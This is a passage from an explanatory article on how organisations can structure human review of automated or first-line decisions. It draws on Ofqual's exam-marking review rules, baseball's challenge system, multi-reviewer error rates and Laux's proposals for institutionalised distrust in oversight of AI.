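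Some organisations also can't find cases with known answers. A hospital can use old scans where later tests settled the diagnosis, but a court doesn't know what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court could put false data into some risk scores, as a software fault did in Allegheny County, but that would test whether judges notice bad data, not whether they predict behaviour well. An organisation that plants errors must also remove every one before anyone acts on it.

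### A standard for intervening

An organisation can tell reviewers how wrong a decision must be before they may change it, instead of changing their pay. Ofqual did this for exam marks in 2016. When a school asks for a review, another examiner checks the original mark, which stands unless the reviewer changes it. Ofqual's *Reflections on our review of marking consultation* (2016) reports that research had shown reviewers were changing perfectly reasonable marks, which could give students who asked for a review an unfair advantage.

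Under Ofqual's *GCSE (9 to 1) qualification level conditions and requirements*, a reviewer must first decide whether the marking contains an error, meaning a mark "which could not reasonably have been awarded". Errors include adding the marks up wrongly, ignoring the mark scheme and exercising academic judgement unreasonably. The reviewer must correct the effect of any error but otherwise leave the mark alone, even if they would have given a different one. Exam boards must train reviewers and monitor whether their decisions are consistent.

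Howard and Black (2017), in *Evaluation of Reviews of Marking and Moderation 2016*, tested how well reviewers followed the rule. They asked senior examiners and subject experts to agree on the mark that the reviewer should have given each paper in a sample (173 papers, according to the education newspaper Schools Week). The original reviewer had given exactly that mark in 28% of cases and a different one in 60%. In a third of the cases where the marks differed, about a fifth of the sample, the reviewer had apparently changed a mark that contained no error.

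Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) describes the same results more favourably, reporting that reviewers followed the rule in a clear majority of cases. It also states that the sample contained only reviews that had changed a mark, including some of the hardest to judge. Unnecessary changes were therefore probably less common among reviews as a whole.

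The rule may have changed behaviour a little. Reviewers changed 19% of challenged grades in 2015 and 18% in 2016. Small mark changes became less common in English, where examiners can reasonably disagree, but not in maths or biology. One would expect this pattern if the rule had worked, though there was no comparison group.

Reviewers who understood the principle didn't always apply it. In a survey of about 1,250 reviewers, Howard and Black found that around half would give a student the benefit of the doubt where the first examiner hadn't. Only 64% had received any training. In Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers marking changes*, an Ofqual official said exam boards had not done enough to change old practices.

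#### Does a standard protect mistakes?

A rule against changing reasonable decisions could also stop reviewers from improving them. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) tested a numerical tolerance, a margin within which the original mark stands. The study estimated each exam paper's true score by averaging several independent marks, and found that the tolerance introduced error, probably because it suppressed examiners' expert judgement.

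Ofqual's rule has no such margin, so reviewers must correct even a one-mark addition error. But it leaves in place some reasonable marks that a careful second examiner would have improved. Ofqual accepts this for fairness, since students who don't request a review keep their reasonable marks too.

The standard also doesn't require a single right answer. In 12% of Howard and Black's sample, mostly English literature papers, the experts couldn't agree on a mark. A reviewer can still ask whether a competent examiner could have given the original mark. An employer could apply a similar test to an automated shortlist, where reasonable people may disagree about the best candidate. The test suits head scans much less well, because a radiologist who thinks the tool has probably missed a bleed should override it, even if missing the bleed was an understandable mistake.

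*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes a European Parliament amendment to the draft AI Act under which reviewers should not interfere if this "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance". That is the right aim, but reviewers can't follow this standard without already knowing whether an override is correct, whereas Ofqual's rule specifies what they should look for.

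### Limiting wrong challenges

Charging a fee when a challenged decision turns out to be right also discourages wrong interventions. Ofqual's *GCSE, AS and A level marking reviews and appeals* (2016) gives average review fees of £31 for a GCSE unit and about £45 for an A level unit. Exam boards charge these fees only if they find no marking error. But the fees also deter families and schools with little money.

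Baseball limits the number of challenges instead. Under the published rules of MLB, the main North American league, each team starts with two challenges to the umpire's ball and strike calls, and loses one only if the umpire was right. *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* therefore advises players not to waste a challenge on an unimportant pitch. Cameras that track the pitch settle each challenge in about 15 seconds. Here a machine checks a human's decision, but the incentive would be the same if a human were checking a machine's.

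Let V be the value of correcting this call and W the value of saving a challenge for later. With probability p that the umpire is wrong, a team should challenge if:

p > W/(V + W)

If correcting this call is worth three times as much as a saved challenge, the team should challenge when its chance of success is above 25%. On the last pitch of the game, a saved challenge is worth nothing, so the team should challenge if there is any chance of success.

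A limit on wrong overrides is better than a cap on all overrides, because a reviewer who is always right never reaches it. If the limit is two, a reviewer whose overrides are right 90% of the time can make 20 on average before reaching it, while one who is right half the time can make four. But if missed errors are much worse than wrong overrides, good reviewers will also be wrong often, and the limit could stop them when they are most needed. The organisation would have to set the limit according to how harmful each kind of mistake is.

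Few hospitals can tell within 15 seconds whether an override was right. A second radiologist could check overrides by the end of the day, but the allowance would then depend on the second radiologist's accuracy. Rationing also gives a salaried reviewer no reason to look for errors. A baseball team looks for them because it wants to win, but a radiologist can avoid losing challenges by never challenging the tool.

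### Who reviews, and who checks the reviewers

Some problems are easier to fix by changing the institution than by changing each reviewer's pay. Laux argues that the people who design oversight should assume that reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives, much as democracies limit the power of officials in case they abuse it. His proposals, mainly for public bodies, include:

- testing whether the oversight works, including how incentives affect it
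- rotating outside auditors, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client
- having groups make some decisions
- allowing appeals, and perhaps making negligent reviewers liable for harm
- publishing how the oversight works and how well it performs

Laux expects these measures to improve incentives more reliably than competence, and some of them conflict. For example, an auditor who frequently changes clients has less time to learn how a system works. He also notes that the effect of incentives on reviewers needs more research, so his list is a reasoned but untested proposal.

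#### More than one reviewer

The effect of having a group decide depends on the rule for combining its members' judgements. Laux points out that a group of two is usually too small to gain much from pooling them. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time, each reviewer catches 60% of its errors and overturns 5% of its correct recommendations, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Who can override | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Error rate after review |
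|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 5% | 6.75% |
| Either of two | 84% | 9.75% | 10.1% |
| Two who must agree | 36% | 0.25% | 3.4% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.7% | 2.4% |

A single reviewer makes this system worse, but a majority vote of three halves its errors. Requiring two reviewers to agree on an override takes less work, because the second needs to see only the cases that the first wants to override, about 8% of the total. But this rule also blocks many needed overrides, so it would be a poor choice if missed errors were far more harmful than wrong overrides.

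Real reviewers' mistakes are not independent. Three radiologists may all misread the same shadow, and Laux warns that group discussion can amplify members' errors. Having reviewers decide separately before they compare answers reduces this amplification, but it does not make them less likely to misread the same shadow.

#### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

Organisations often ask for a written reason only when a reviewer changes a decision, which makes accepting it easier. If a correct decision earns £1 and writing a reason takes effort worth 20p, the reviewer's threshold for overriding rises from 50% to 60% confidence that the automated decision is wrong.

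Ofqual's rules require reviewers to give reasons for any determination, including a decision to leave the mark alone. The exam board Pearson's case shows why this might matter. Between 2016 and 2019, about 9% of its reviews went, at least in part, to examiners who had done some of the original marking. In some of these cases, Pearson required a report only if the examiner wanted to change a mark. Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty* (2022), which proposed a £1.2 million fine for allowing such reviews, concluded that this reporting rule did not guard against examiners wrongly approving their own work. Ofqual found no evidence that any student had received the wrong result.

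Reasons can easily become a formality, as in Kentucky, where judges could override a recommendation by writing "flight risk". Requiring them for every acceptance would also take a lot of time. An organisation could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, chosen after the reviewer has decided, and require a detail that someone else can check. A radiologist, for example, might have to name the image they based their decision on. Because acceptances and overrides would be equally likely to need a reason, the extra work wouldn't favour either.

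#### Discretion for reviewers who have earned it

An organisation could also let reviewers override freely only if their record shows that their overrides reduce harm, and send other reviewers' overrides to a second person. The evidence on bail gives this idea some support, because judges who did badly at first tended to keep doing badly. But neither experience nor override rates identified the better judges, so a court would have to measure their accuracy.

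Paying reviewers according to how often their overrides are right requires a lot of data. It takes about 200 checked overrides to reliably distinguish a reviewer who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time. A reviewer who overrides 8% of cases would need to review 2,500 cases to reach that number. Reviewers could also protect their record by overriding only when they are almost certain, which would let more errors through. The organisation therefore also has to measure what share of errors they catch, for example by including cases with known errors.

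Where individual records are too short, an organisation can pool them and grant discretion by type of case. The car parts retailer, for example, could let its managers override prices for products whose sales are still growing, where they did better than its tool, and require a second opinion for other products. It would need to let through a random sample of the restricted overrides to find out whether the managers had improved.
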